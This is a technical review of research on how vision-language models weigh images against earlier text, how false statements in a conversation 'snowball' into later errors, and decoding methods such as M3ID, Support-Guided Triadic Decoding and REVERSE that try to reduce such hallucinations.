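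True text becomes outdated when the scene changes. *When Memory Lies* (2026) tests agents that move through a grid and keep notes about which squares are safe. When asked to check their notes against a new picture of the grid, a Claude model flagged 92.5% of the dangerously outdated notes and only 1.4% of the correct notes about safe squares. A GLM model flagged 4.5% and 5.0%, respectively, so its checks did not distinguish outdated notes from correct ones, and its explanations often described squares in ways that did not match the picture.

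## How text and image are weighed inside the network

Experiments on dialogues and swapped images, which change a model's input and record its answers, show that earlier text can outweigh an image, but not how. A model might draw on the image less as its own text grows, or it might use the image as much as before but give the text more weight. To find out, researchers have measured attention, removed parts of the input and changed the network's internal activations.

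### What each measurement can prove

A vision-language model has dozens of layers, each with several attention heads that work in parallel. For every new token, a head distributes attention weights across the earlier tokens and takes a weighted sum of the information stored at each. The image's attention share is the total weight on the image tokens, usually averaged over heads and layers.

A token's low share of attention does not necessarily mean it has little influence, because the weighted sum also depends on what each token contributes. Suppose a photo shows a cat, the earlier text mentions a dog, and a single attention head determines which animal the model names. Positive numbers make "cat" more likely.

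| Source | Attention weight | Effect per unit of weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image tokens | 0.1 | +20 | +2.0 |
| Text tokens | 0.9 | −1 | −0.9 |

The image gets a tenth of the attention, and the total is +1.1, so the model answers "cat". Without the image, the text gets all the attention, the total is −1, and the model answers "dog".

The image's share of attention can shrink as the text grows, even if the attention scores of the image tokens stay the same. If 100 image tokens and 100 text tokens all have equal scores, the image's share is 50%. After another 300 text tokens with the same scores, it is 20%. A later token can also use information from the image without attending to the image tokens, because earlier text tokens may already carry that information.

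Removing the image and measuring the change in the output is more direct, but the result depends on how the experimenter removes it. Rerunning all the text without the image also removes any information already carried from the image into the text's internal representations. Deleting only the stored image tokens partway through an answer leaves that information in place. With either method, the remaining input may be unlike anything in the model's training, which alone could change the output.

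Activation patching tests the parts of the network separately. An experimenter runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as a photo of a yellow banana and the same photo with the banana recoloured blue. The experimenter then copies one internal activation from the yellow run into the blue run and checks whether the answer moves towards "yellow". Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, score such tests by how much of the difference the copied activation restores:

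restoration = (gap after patching − gap before patching) / (gap in the source run − gap before patching)

The gap is the logit of one answer minus the logit of the other. Suppose "yellow" minus "blue" is −3 in the blue run, +3 in the yellow run and 0 in the blue run after patching. The restoration is 3/6, or 0.5, which means that patching that activation alone closes half of the difference. Ablation sets an activation to zero to test whether the model's output depends on it. Both methods can identify causes, but only of the difference between the inputs the experimenter chose, so patching between two banana photos cannot reveal the effect of a false sentence.

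### The image's declining effect on a caption

Favero, Zancato and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, compared a model's next-token predictions with and without the image as it wrote a caption. Using the earlier notation, with v for the image, x for the prompt and y for the caption so far, their measure of visual dependence at token t is

VD(t) = H( p(· | v, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), p(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

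H(p, q) = √( ½ Σᵢ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² )

H is the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no token in common. As LLaVA's captions of COCO photographs grew longer, the distance fell and the number of false objects rose.

The distance can fall even if the model has not started to neglect the image. Suppose that at the start of a caption the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1 with the photo, and 0.5 each without it, for a distance of 0.32. The model then writes that a cat is asleep on the sofa. The next time it has to name the animal, it gives "cat" 0.98 with the photo and 0.95 without it, for a distance of 0.06. The image matters less because a true sentence in the caption now contains the same information. Favero and colleagues also make this point, and add that some words never need the image. For example, a model can complete "Peanut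 bu" from text alone.

The distance would be just as low if the sentence had wrongly mentioned a dog and the model had followed it. To separate the two cases, researchers would need to measure visual dependence at the same word after a true sentence and after a false one. The rise in false objects isn't conclusive either, because a model also has fewer obvious things left to describe late in a caption.

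Favero and colleagues built a correction on their measurement, called M3ID. It amplifies whatever the image adds to the prediction, and does so more strongly as the text grows:

corrected score = l(with image) + ((1 − γₜ)/γₜ) × [ l(with image) − l(without image) ], where γₜ = e^(−λt)

Here l is the logarithm of a token's probability, and λ sets how fast the correction grows. In the first section's example, the image contributed −2 to the log-odds of "yes" and a false sentence contributed +4. Both runs include the sentence, so subtracting one run's log-odds from the other's leaves only the image's −2. Once the multiplier exceeds 1, the image outweighs the sentence and the answer becomes "no". If λ were 0.02, this would take about 35 tokens.

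However, M3ID turns the correction off when the model's next token already has a high probability, to protect words like "butter". The false sentence in the example raised the probability of "yes" to 0.88, so a threshold below that would leave the error uncorrected. M3ID still reduced the percentage of false objects in captions by 25% for a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA.

Anand, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *CRoPS*, found the same decline in visual dependence. They also measured visuotextual dependency, the distance between the full model and a run that lacks both the image and the text tokens with the most attention. This distance did not fall as the caption grew. They conclude that late in a caption, the model depends mainly on text.

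That conclusion is plausible, but the curve would probably stay high even if it were false. As the caption grows, the number of text tokens kept in the reduced run levels off, so the experiment deletes a larger share of the text at each step. The deleted text also includes parts of the prompt and is mostly true, so removing it could disrupt the prediction for many reasons.

Anand and colleagues derived a method from the curve that gives a better idea of how much the text matters. It subtracts the predictions of deliberately impaired runs from those of the full model, as contrastive decoding does. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this lowered the share of captions with a false object from 57.0% to 39.5%, compared with 47.1% for M3ID. In a comparison that varied what one of the impaired runs lacked, the share was 45.4% with only the image removed and 43.2% with key text removed as well, so the text accounted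 for about two points of the improvement.

### Removing the image from a chain of thought

A model partway through a long chain of thought can often do without the image. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*, divided the reasoning of QVQ-72B-Preview, an early visual reasoning model from Alibaba, into eight parts. They cut it off at different points, removed the image and had the model finish. They excluded the 30.9% of questions that the model could answer without ever having the image. Accuracy on the rest was 43.1% with the image throughout and 40.9% when they removed it halfway. Removing it early lowered accuracy by about 20%.

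Sun and colleagues gave the model the first part of its reasoning as a new prompt without the image, so the model kept only the information from the image that it had written down. When the prompt included at least half of the reasoning, the text alone was nearly enough.

Newer models show a similar pattern. Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, tested eight models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL-3.5 and Molmo2 families. Attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of generated tokens and then declined. Because attention to the image may not reflect its influence on the answer, they also deleted all the stored image tokens at set points in the answer. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-32B on four tests.

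| Test | Image kept | Deleted at token 50 | At 100 | At 200 | At 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogicVista (logic puzzles) | 51.56% | 27.90% | 35.49% | 45.98% | 47.54% |
| WeMath (mathematics) | 74.31% | 67.64% | 70.29% | 73.62% | 73.91% |
| MMStar (mixed questions) | 62.33% | 56.87% | 60.80% | 61.13% | 61.80% |
| HallusionBench (illusions and misleading images) | 75.71% | 74.24% | 75.50% | 75.60% | 75.60% |

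Sammani and Deligiannis suggest token 200 as a generally good point to discard the image. But many answers end before then, so the deletion cannot affect them. For each test, they report the average share of the prompt that the deletion removed, counting zero when an answer ended too soon or became longer than usual. On HallusionBench, this share fell from 53.1% at token 50 to 4.6% at token 200, so the later score barely tests the effect of removing the image. On LogicVista, the share was still 28.2% at token 300, and accuracy was still four points below normal. A model that writes a long answer to a visual puzzle may need the image for longer than the averages suggest.

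The early deletions are more informative because they affected most answers. On HallusionBench, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 73.82% when it had the image throughout and 73.92% when the image was removed from token 50 onward. Unlike Sun and colleagues, Sammani and Deligiannis kept the stored representations of the earlier words, which may have held information from the image that the words don't state.

A second experiment suggests that such a transfer happens. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 74.25% on WeMath without image tokens in its last 10 layers, almost the same as normal, but only 53.91% without them in its last 15. By the final layers, the text tokens seem to hold what the model needs from the image.

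Averages also hide differences between tokens. *Reasoning Within the Mind* (2025) measured how much each token in a chain of thought changed when the experimenters altered the image, and found that only a small subset depended strongly on the image. A model that reads a length off a diagram and then calculates with it for 200 tokens will have low average dependence on the image, even if that length determines the answer.

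Relying on written text is therefore often sensible, as in Osaka and colleagues' experiment with coloured shapes, but it becomes harmful when the text is wrong or incomplete. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) reports that longer reasoning helps with hard problems but can lead to errors on basic visual questions, and attributes this to "visual forgetting". However, neither that explanation nor the deletion experiments distinguish between a model that underuses the image and one that relies on a false sentence about it.

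### Scores that track position instead of content

Some methods for detecting hallucinations flag an object as doubtful when the model gives little attention to the image, or much attention to its own earlier text, while naming it. These attention scores might seem to measure snowballing directly if earlier false text caused the model to name the object.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, found that hallucination scores based on a model's internal signals mostly reflect how late a word comes in the caption. They compared seven detection methods on captions from six models. Averaged over the models, a randomly chosen false object came later in the caption than a randomly chosen real one 79.7% of the time. The best method scored the false object higher 81.3% of the time, which is hardly better than using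 position alone.

To test whether the scores depend on position, they took objects from the fifth sentence onwards and changed the text before them. In one version they deleted all the preceding sentences, which removed their content and moved the object earlier. In the other they replaced those sentences with text that did not describe the image, which removed the content but kept the object's position roughly the same. If, for example, deletion lowers a score by 1 and replacement lowers it by 0.07, position accounts for 93% of the fall.

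| Detection score | What it measures | Share of the fall due to position |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual Lens | Similarity between the word and parts of the image | 20% |
| GLSim | The same, combined with similarity to the prompt | 67% |
| SVAR | Attention to the image | 93% |
| PAS | Attention to earlier caption text | 98% |

These figures are for LLaVA-1.5-13B. Removing the preceding text changed the two attention scores a great deal, but removing only its content changed them very little, so they are poor evidence that any particular earlier statement influenced the object. The scores also worked almost as well when the researchers replaced the photo with a plain grey image. When the model was prompted to describe the smallest and least obvious objects first, so that false objects came earlier, the performance of both scores fell close to chance.

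Chen, Yang and colleagues also used the grey image to help separate two groups of errors. They gave the model its caption with the grey image and classed an error as language-based if the model still predicted the false object from the words before it. Methods that read the network's internal signals did better on these errors than methods that use only output probabilities, but not on the other errors. Most snowballed errors would probably be classed as language-based, but so would errors that follow from true text. For example, the word "kitchen" can lead a model to mention a refrigerator even when everything earlier in the caption is true.

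### When one agent describes the image to the next

In a multi-agent system, several copies of a model work on a task in turn, and each receives the text that earlier copies wrote. If one copy mentions a dog that isn't in the image, the next may treat the dog as real. This text resembles self-generated text because the same kind of model wrote it, and outside text because it arrives as part of the instructions.

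Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied what they call multi-agent hallucination snowballing in *Visual Multi-Agent System*, a paper that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They traced attention over 20 turns, mainly in LLaVA-NeXT-7B on POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether objects are in an image. The image's average share of attention fell from 0.165 at the first turn to 0.099 at the tenth and 0.063 at the twentieth, while attention to the instructions, which include the earlier agents' text, rose.

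Part of this fall probably comes from the longer input. Even if the image tokens' attention scores had not changed, their share would have dropped from 0.165 to 0.063 if the combined weight of everything else, before normalisation, had nearly tripled, and nineteen more rounds of text could easily do that. But a longer input would also reduce the share of the system prompt, the fixed text at the start of the input, and that share stayed about the same. The model therefore probably also gave the image less weight.

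Attention to the image fell by 60% in the middle layer, compared with 21% in the first and 30% in the last. At the first turn, this attention peaked clearly in the middle layers, where earlier research had found that image and text information mostly combine. By the twentieth turn, the peak had almost disappeared.

Yu and colleagues then looked at individual image tokens. They called a token unimodal if attention to it rose to a single peak and then fell across the middle layers. Unimodal tokens made up 1.22% of the image tokens at the first turn and 0.10% at the twentieth, and they usually lay on the part of the image the question was about. To test whether these tokens mattered, the researchers deleted various groups of tokens in the middle layers. With no tokens deleted, the score was 85.2.

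| Image tokens deleted in the middle layers | A quarter of the group | The whole group |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens with little attention throughout | 84.3 | 78.3 |
| Random tokens | 78.9 | 59.0 |
| Tokens with rising attention | 79.4 | 52.3 |
| Tokens with falling attention | 78.3 | 52.9 |
| Unimodal tokens | 52.9 | 25.3 |

The unimodal tokens clearly matter more than the others, but the score of 25.3 is hard to interpret. If it is plain accuracy, a model guessing without the image would do better, getting about half of the yes/no questions right, so the deletion may have disrupted the model's answers in other ways. Deleting any of these groups in the deep layers lowered the score by less than four points, which agrees with Sammani and Deligiannis's finding that image tokens matter little in the last layers.

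The proposed remedy, ViF, passes the unimodal tokens from each agent to the next. A small network first combines them with the instructions, and the next agent receives the result placed between its own image tokens and the text. ViF also shifts attention in the middle layers from the instructions and the least active image tokens to the other image tokens. The relayed tokens repeat the parts of the image that influenced the previous agent. They add no new evidence, because each agent already has the original image.

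With LLaVA-NeXT-7B agents connected in a circle, ViF raised the POPE score from 91.0 to 93.3 and the HallusionBench score from 53.1 to 55.7. The share of captions with a false object fell from 43.0% to 41.2%. Both parts of the method contributed, since the POPE score was 91.7 with only a quarter of the relayed tokens and 91.9 without the shift in attention. Yu and colleagues also report a much larger change, a 39.8% fall, in their own snowballing score, which combines the amount of hallucination with its spread between agents.

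The number of turns made a clearer difference. Without ViF, performance began to decline at about five turns, and after 20 it was worse than a single agent's. With ViF, performance kept improving. This pattern is consistent with errors spreading from agent to agent, but longer inputs could have the same effect. Yu and colleagues did not replace a false message with a true one of equal length, so we cannot tell from their results how many later errors came from earlier false messages.

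### An image with a false caption

Experiments with conflicting inputs can show how a model chooses between two sources. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) paired images with false captions, such as a photo of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat". They asked four models of about 7 billion parameters to report either what the image showed or what the caption said.

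Neither the image nor the text dominated across all models and datasets. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision tended to report what the image showed even when asked about the caption. Qwen2.5-VL often reported the caption when asked about the tiny pictures in the CIFAR image-recognition dataset, but was more balanced on other datasets. LLaVA-1.5 followed the caption on some datasets. In the *Words or Vision* experiments, text misled most models, but all the questions were about the image, so a bias towards images could not have caused errors.

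The models had the information to answer correctly. Probes could recover both the image's label and the caption's label from the internal activations, and in the last layers they could also detect whether the two agreed. The relative prominence of the two labels varied. Hua and colleagues grouped the activations into clusters and checked whether the clusters matched the images or the captions. The more closely the clusters matched the source the model was asked about, relative to the other source, the more accurate the model was (correlation 0.94).

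Some attention heads in Qwen2.5-VL affected this balance. Hua and colleagues multiplied the output of one head at a time by factors from −10 to 10. Amplifying certain heads always favoured the image, and amplifying others always favoured the caption. Amplifying a third group, which they called router heads, favoured whichever source the question asked for. Multiplying one router head's output by 10 improved accuracy on nearly all the datasets, for both kinds of question.

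This is closer to snowballing than most work on conflicting inputs, because the falsehood is in the text that the model reads. But the caption is clearly labelled, and the question specifies which source to use. In an ordinary conversation, the model's earlier sentence about a dog is not labelled as a source competing with the image, so a router head would have no instruction about which to use.

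### An image that contradicts stored knowledge

Other experiments use images that contradict what the model learned in training. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on images of recoloured objects, such as a blue banana, and asked for the colour. The internal scores in the last layer were higher for the visible colour than for the usual one in 58 to 96% of cases, depending on the model.

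When a model wrongly answered "yellow", a simple probe could still identify the correct colour, blue, from its early layers almost as well as when the model answered correctly. The difference appeared later, in the final logits for blue and yellow. This fits the recovery at turn 6 of *MM-Snowball*, where models could still describe an image after answering wrongly about it.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used patching to locate the information. At a layer where the model normally starts to favour the visible colour over the usual one, they replaced the activations from the blue banana with those from a yellow one. This changed 60 to 84% of answers from the visible colour to the usual one when they patched every token, but only 0 to 1% when they patched just the last token. Patching only the image tokens produced most or all of the full effect, while patching only the text tokens produced almost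 none.

The text tokens in this experiment belonged to the question, which was the same in both runs, and there was no false history to patch. The result therefore doesn't show that text has little causal influence on an answer.

Lietzow and colleagues kept the image fixed and changed the question. When the picture showed a blue strawberry, they asked either what colour this strawberry is or what colour a strawberry usually is. Five models from three families answered the first question well. On the second, which called for general knowledge, their accuracy was only 17.7 to 55.7%, mostly because they reported the colour in the picture.

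Lietzow and colleagues patched each attention head at the last token to find out how the models sometimes gave the usual colour. They found that 2.5 to 4.8% of the heads had a strong effect. Some of these promoted the change of answer, and a smaller or similar number opposed it. Switching off all the promoting heads together changed 68 to 96% of correct answers about usual colours to the visible colour, but it changed only 0.8 to 7.5% of correct answers about the visible colour. The models therefore reported what was in the image by default, and needed a small set of heads to override it with stored knowledge.

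The asymmetry held in a small test on other subjects, such as a snowplough clearing sand. Switching off the promoting heads changed 38 to 59% of knowledge-based answers and 4 to 14% of visual ones. But the size of the asymmetry depends on how the experimenters choose the heads. When they chose heads by varying the image instead of the question, switching them off changed up to 40.6% of visual answers.

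The experiment also shows that heads can influence an answer without changing the share of attention they give to the image. In the Qwen and LLaVA-NeXT models, this share was 0.19 to 0.24 higher on average for the important heads when the question was about the picture. In Google's PaliGemma, the share hardly changed between the two questions, yet switching off the promoting heads changed 95.9% of knowledge-based answers in the smaller version. Those heads attended to much the same places for both questions but drew different information from them, which an analysis of attention alone would have missed.

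Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, studied a similar conflict in which part of the influence comes from text. They gave models a picture of a wolf howling at the sun and the unfinished sentence "The wolf is howling at the". Without the picture, LLaVA-NeXT-7B gave "moon" a probability of 78%. Adding the picture lowered this to 17% and made "sun" more likely. The model preferred the usual ending in only 27% of cases across the whole test. The 20 attention heads that most favoured the visible scene gave about 60% of their attention to the image, roughly twice as much as the 20 that most favoured stored knowledge. Changing the attention weights of both groups shifted the model's predictions in either direction.

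### Why stored knowledge differs from false text

Even if vision usually prevails over stored knowledge, it can lose to a false description, as it did when LLaVA-1.5 gave up 78% of its correct answers after being given one. The two conflicts involve different kinds of information. The belief that strawberries are usually red is about strawberries in general, so a single blue one does not contradict it. The sentence "the strawberry in this photo is red" is about the same object as the image, so it cannot be true if the image shows a blue strawberry.

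Stored knowledge is in the network's weights. Ortu and colleagues found that it entered their models' predictions mainly through the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. A false sentence, by contrast, is part of the input, and attention heads can copy its words directly into the answer. The heads that Lietzow and colleagues identified might play no part in this copying, so switching them off might not affect snowballing.

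The model's own text and the associations it learned in training can also work together. If a model has written that a dog is on the sofa, it may only be copying when it mentions the dog again, but if it adds that the dog has a red collar, it is also using learned associations. Running the strawberry experiment with a false sentence in the history would show whether the same heads are involved.

### Following one false word forward

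To explain snowballing fully, an experiment would have to trace how a particular false word affects the words after it. Published tracing experiments mostly start from the image. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds noise to the image tokens and restores one component at a time to find which components carry visual information to the answer. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces paths from regions of an image to the words of a caption. *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) also examines the tokens that name an object, but these refer to the object the question is about.

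In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) looked for heads whose attention to the image drops around false object words, then switched these heads off to see which affected the probability of those words. Intervening on 32 heads cut the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions with a false object from 37% to 23%. But the captions became shorter and more cautious, and the share of real objects they mentioned fell from 78% to 70%. The experiment shows that these heads help to produce false objects, but it does not separate a caption's first false object from later ones it may have caused.

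The closest causal evidence comes from interventions on longer passages. Fan and colleagues nearly eliminated a model's old answers by blocking attention to its old reasoning. Peng and colleagues reduced later false objects by replacing a whole sentence in a caption. These results show that earlier text affects later text, but not which words matter, which attention heads carry their effect, or whether a false word acts differently from a true one.

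Patching could answer those questions. An experimenter could run a model twice on a photo of a sofa with a cushion on it, once with "There is a dog on the sofa" in its history and once with "There is a cushion on the sofa". Both histories would end with the same neutral question about the room. The experimenter would then copy the activations at "cushion" into the run that contains "dog", one layer at a time, to find where the false word begins to influence the answer. If the copied activations restored the correct answer, the effect would have to come from that word, because the photo and all the other words would be the same.

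## Discounting only the unsupported parts of a conversation

Residual Visual Decoding and *MM-Snowball*'s Conflict-Aware Visual Rectification both discount the whole history, including its true statements. But real conversations mix text worth keeping with text worth dropping. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) studied text-only conversations between people and chatbots. About 36% of the users' later messages made sense without the earlier conversation. Hiding the model's earlier replies but keeping the user's messages lowered answer quality modestly, and deleting the whole history lowered it much more.

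The earlier replies also did harm. An AI judge found that GPT-5.2 had wrongly carried something over from an earlier reply in 104 of 729 turns (14.3%). Most cases involved reused code or ignored instructions, while 27 (3.7% of all turns) involved false facts. In the three most common categories, every flagged error disappeared when the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. But they reran only the flagged turns, so any errors flagged by mistake would probably have disappeared too.

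Huang and colleagues then trained a classifier to decide, for each new message, whether the model should see its earlier replies. The classifier preserved over 99% of the performance with 87% of the tokens. But it keeps all of the replies or none, so it cannot remove a false reply and keep a true one.

### Scoring each earlier answer

Support-Guided Triadic Decoding, the training-free method by Li and colleagues, judges earlier answers separately. It uses a second model, BLIP, which dates from 2022, to check them against the image:

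1. The method rewrites the earlier question so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "it" with "the car".
2. It lists alternative answers of the same type. For a yes/no question, this is the opposite answer. For colours, numbers and positions, the alternatives come from a fixed list.
3. BLIP receives the image and the question, and gives each possible answer a log-likelihood.
4. The method compares the earlier answer with each alternative and averages the results.

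With a for the earlier answer, b₁ … b_M for the alternatives, ℓ for BLIP's log-likelihood and σ for the logistic function, the support score is

s = (1/M) × Σₘ σ( ℓ(a) − ℓ(bₘ) )

The score lies between 0 and 1, and the method treats an answer as doubtful if it scores 0.5 or less. Suppose a photo shows a blue car that an earlier answer called red. BLIP gives "red" a log-likelihood of −3, "blue" −0.5, "white" −2 and "green" −2.5. Comparing "red" with each alternative gives 0.08, 0.27 and 0.38, which average 0.24, so the answer is doubtful.

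### Combining three predictions

For each new token, the tested model then makes three predictions:

- The full-history prediction uses the conversation unchanged.
- The weakened-history prediction uses the same conversation but subtracts 4 from the attention scores that later tokens give to the doubtful answers. This divides their weight, relative to the other text, by e⁴, or about 55. A doubtful answer that would have received 60% of a token's attention now gets less than 3%.
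- The answer-free prediction keeps the user's questions but removes all the model's earlier answers. It also uses a version of the image that emphasises one of five regions, which another BLIP model chooses to match the current question.

The method combines their logits as follows:

z = z_weak + ω × z_free + (1 + ω) × α × (z_weak − z_full)

Li and colleagues set ω to 0.75 and α to 2, so the last term multiplies the difference by 3.5. That difference estimates what the doubtful answers contributed. If weakening them lowers a word's logit, the last term lowers it further.

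In this invented continuation of the example, the user asks for the car's colour again.

| Prediction | "Red" | "Blue" |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 5 | 2 |
| Weakened history | 4.5 | 2 |
| Answer-free | 1 | 4 |
| Weakened + 0.75 × answer-free | 5.25 | 5 |
| The same + 3.5 × (weakened − full) | 3.5 | 5 |

"Red" still wins after the first two terms, and the last term changes the answer. If BLIP had missed the false answer, the weakened and full histories would be identical, so the last term would be zero and "red" would win by 5.75 to 5.

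Because this combination can also promote unsuitable words, a final filter removes any word whose probability under the weakened history is less than β times that of the most likely word. The method sets β between 0.05 and 0.5:

β = 0.05 + 0.45 × g × s_min

Here g measures how well the answer-free prediction agrees with the most likely word, and s_min is the lowest support score in the history. In the example, g is 0.05 and s_min is 0.24, so β is about 0.055. "Blue" is 8% as likely as "red", so it passes the filter, but a fixed β of 0.5 would remove it. On MMHalSnowball, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy given false histories was 39.35% with that fixed β and 48.34% with the adjustable one.

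### What the selection contributes

The table gives the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B on both benchmarks that Li and colleagues used, and of the newer Qwen3-VL-8B on VisDiaHalBench's five-turn dialogues.

| Model and benchmark | Method | No history | True history | False history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, MMHalSnowball | None | 71.00% | 88.74% | 14.72% |
| | Residual Visual Decoding | 71.00% | 83.87% | 32.62% |
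| | Support-Guided Triadic Decoding | 77.30% | 91.17% | 48.34% |
| LLaVA-1.5, VisDiaHalBench | None | 77.16% | 86.38% | 30.72% |
| | Residual Visual Decoding | 77.16% | 87.20% | 43.36% |
| | Support-Guided Triadic Decoding | 83.06% | 91.28% | 83.04% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, VisDiaHalBench | None | 80.86% | 88.44% | 54.62% |
| | Residual Visual Decoding | 80.86% | 82.04% | 76.90% |
| | Support-Guided Triadic Decoding | 81.52% | 87.10% | 80.66% |

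Some of LLaVA-1.5's improvement does not depend on the conversation, since its accuracy also rises by about six points with no history. The answer-free prediction, which focuses on one region of the image, must account for that part. Li and colleagues removed one prediction at a time to separate the contributions. These figures are LLaVA-1.5's accuracy with false histories.

| Predictions used | MMHalSnowball | VisDiaHalBench |
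|---|---|---|
| Full history only | 14.72% | 30.72% |
| Full history and answer-free | 24.39% | 61.38% |
| Full and weakened history | 39.05% | 72.66% |
| Weakened history and answer-free | 45.59% | 81.60% |
| All three | 48.34% | 83.04% |

Weakening the doubtful answers matters most on both benchmarks. But the method is only partly selective, because adding only the answer-free prediction doubles the accuracy on VisDiaHalBench, and that prediction is made without any of the earlier answers, true or false.

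A more direct test of selection is to weaken every answer that BLIP can score, whatever its score. On MMHalSnowball, this raised accuracy with false histories from 48.34% to 51.23%, but cut accuracy with true histories from 91.17% to 79.25%. Selection therefore kept about nine-tenths of the benefit of weakening and avoided nearly all the harm. On VisDiaHalBench, selection made little difference, adding 1.6 points with true histories and 0.3 with false ones.

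With false histories, deleting the doubtful answers, though simpler, did worse than weakening them, by 1.63 points on MMHalSnowball and 12.70 on VisDiaHalBench. Li and colleagues suggest that deletion also discards reliable details that later turns need.

On Qwen3-VL-8B, Residual Visual Decoding loses 6.40 points when the history is true and gains 22.28 when it is false, so it helps on average only if more than 22% of histories are false. Support-Guided Triadic Decoding loses 1.34 points and gains 26.04, which lowers the threshold to about 5%. This lower threshold is the main advantage of selective distrust, because most of what a good model writes is true.

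The method needs three forward passes for every token, as Residual Visual Decoding does. BLIP must also score each earlier answer once and compare five versions of the image with each new question. The method requires access to the model's attention scores, so users of a closed model cannot add it themselves.

### What the scorer can miss

Because the support score averages over the alternatives, a false answer can pass even when BLIP scores the true one clearly higher. Suppose BLIP still scores "blue" 2.5 higher than "red", but now scores "red" 3 higher than both "white" and "green". The comparisons give 0.08, 0.95 and 0.95, which average 0.66, so the method treats "red" as supported. A longer list of colours makes this more likely. Comparing the earlier answer only with its highest-scoring alternative would avoid the problem. The benchmarks may not reveal this weakness, because a model's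 own mistakes, unlike MMHalSnowball's planted answers, are often close to the truth, and the average is likely to accept them.

The method also depends on how accurately BLIP interprets the image. If BLIP misses a small object that the tested model correctly described, the method will discount a true answer. This may partly explain the 1.34-point loss for Qwen3-VL-8B with true histories. BLIP's own accuracy on the final questions would be a useful baseline. If BLIP can answer most of them, some of the improvement may come from using a second model rather than from making better use of the conversation.

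Many statements have no fixed list of alternatives. The method does not score ambiguous answers or those without clear alternatives, so they keep their full influence in two of the three predictions. Captions are even harder to score, because someone must first divide them into separate claims and write a question for each. The deletion test on MMHalSnowball suggests that the method missed many false descriptions, unless the deletions themselves confused the model. Accuracy reached only about 47%, whereas deleting every false description should have brought it close to the 77.30% that the method reaches with no history.

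The supplied histories may also inflate the method's results. Another model, InternVL3.5-8B, reached 82.78% accuracy on VisDiaHalBench with false histories and 78.84% with none. Li and colleagues attribute this to useful information in the other turns. Another possible reason is that the last term of the formula penalises the false answer given in the history, which rules out one wrong option. A false statement about something else would not help the model in this way.

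### Stopping a false phrase during generation

An alternative is to catch the error before it enters the history. In *Generate, but Verify*, Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) trained models to do this with a method called REVERSE. They used fixed rules and GPT-4o-mini to create false versions of answers in LLaVA's training data, giving 3.8 million correct and 2.9 million false answers. One special marker follows each supported phrase, and another follows each false phrase. The training loss excludes the words inside false phrases, so the model learns to mark these phrases but not to generate them.

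During generation, REVERSE works as follows:

1. At the end of each phrase, the software checks how probable the model finds the marker for a false phrase. For LLaVA, the usual threshold is only 0.003.
2. If the probability is higher, the software returns to the last trusted phrase and the model tries again, with more randomness each time. The software can also add a hint to the prompt that lists the doubtful phrases.
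3. After 10 failed attempts, it returns to the last sentence boundary.
4. After 50 attempts in total, it stops and warns the user that it could not correct a hallucination.

SENTINEL only makes false sentences less likely. REVERSE can also remove a false sentence that the model has started to write, so that later text doesn't build on it.

*Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents Verifier-Guided Decoding, which trains a small classifier on about 4,000 labelled object mentions instead of retraining the model. The classifier uses how much attention each of the model's heads gives to the image and to the start of the input. When it flags an object as doubtful, the software goes back, blocks the object's name and its synonyms, and lets the model continue. To check that the classifier does more than track an object's position, Yang and colleagues compared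 objects of the same category at similar points in the caption. The classifier still ranked a false object as riskier than a real one 88% of the time.

*CLOSE* (Wang and Lai, 2026) instead asks the model about each object in a separate run that contains the image but not the caption. The models denied 44 to 62% of their own false objects, well below the two-thirds to nine-tenths suggested by Han and colleagues' small sample. CLOSE combines the answer with signals from inside the network and rejects a chosen share of the riskiest objects. It also checks for substitutes, because the model may write a blocked object another way. In one caption, LLaVA-1.5 wrote "bowel" after the software had blocked "bowl".

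Wang and Lai also asked about each object with the caption left in the input, which is close to the counterfactual test for text the model wrote itself. Without the caption, the model gave a real object a higher probability of "yes" than a false one 90 to 95% of the time. With the caption, this figure fell by 0.6 to 2.7 percentage points. But the measure compares objects with each other, so if the caption made "yes" more likely for every object it named, many answers could change from "no" to "yes" while the ranking stayed almost the same.

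All three methods become less informative as they become stricter. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The figures for captions with a false object come from COCO, and those for the share of real objects mentioned come from another image set, AMBER.

| Method | Captions with a false object | Real objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 51.0% |
| REVERSE, usual setting | 37.0% | 52.2% |
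| REVERSE, strict | 13.6% | 26.9% |
| Verifier-Guided Decoding, usual setting | 34.8% | 50.8% |
| Verifier-Guided Decoding, strict | 13.4% | 38.2% |
| CLOSE, rejecting 20% of objects | 29.2% | 50.3% |
| CLOSE, rejecting 40% | 6.6% | 41.8% |

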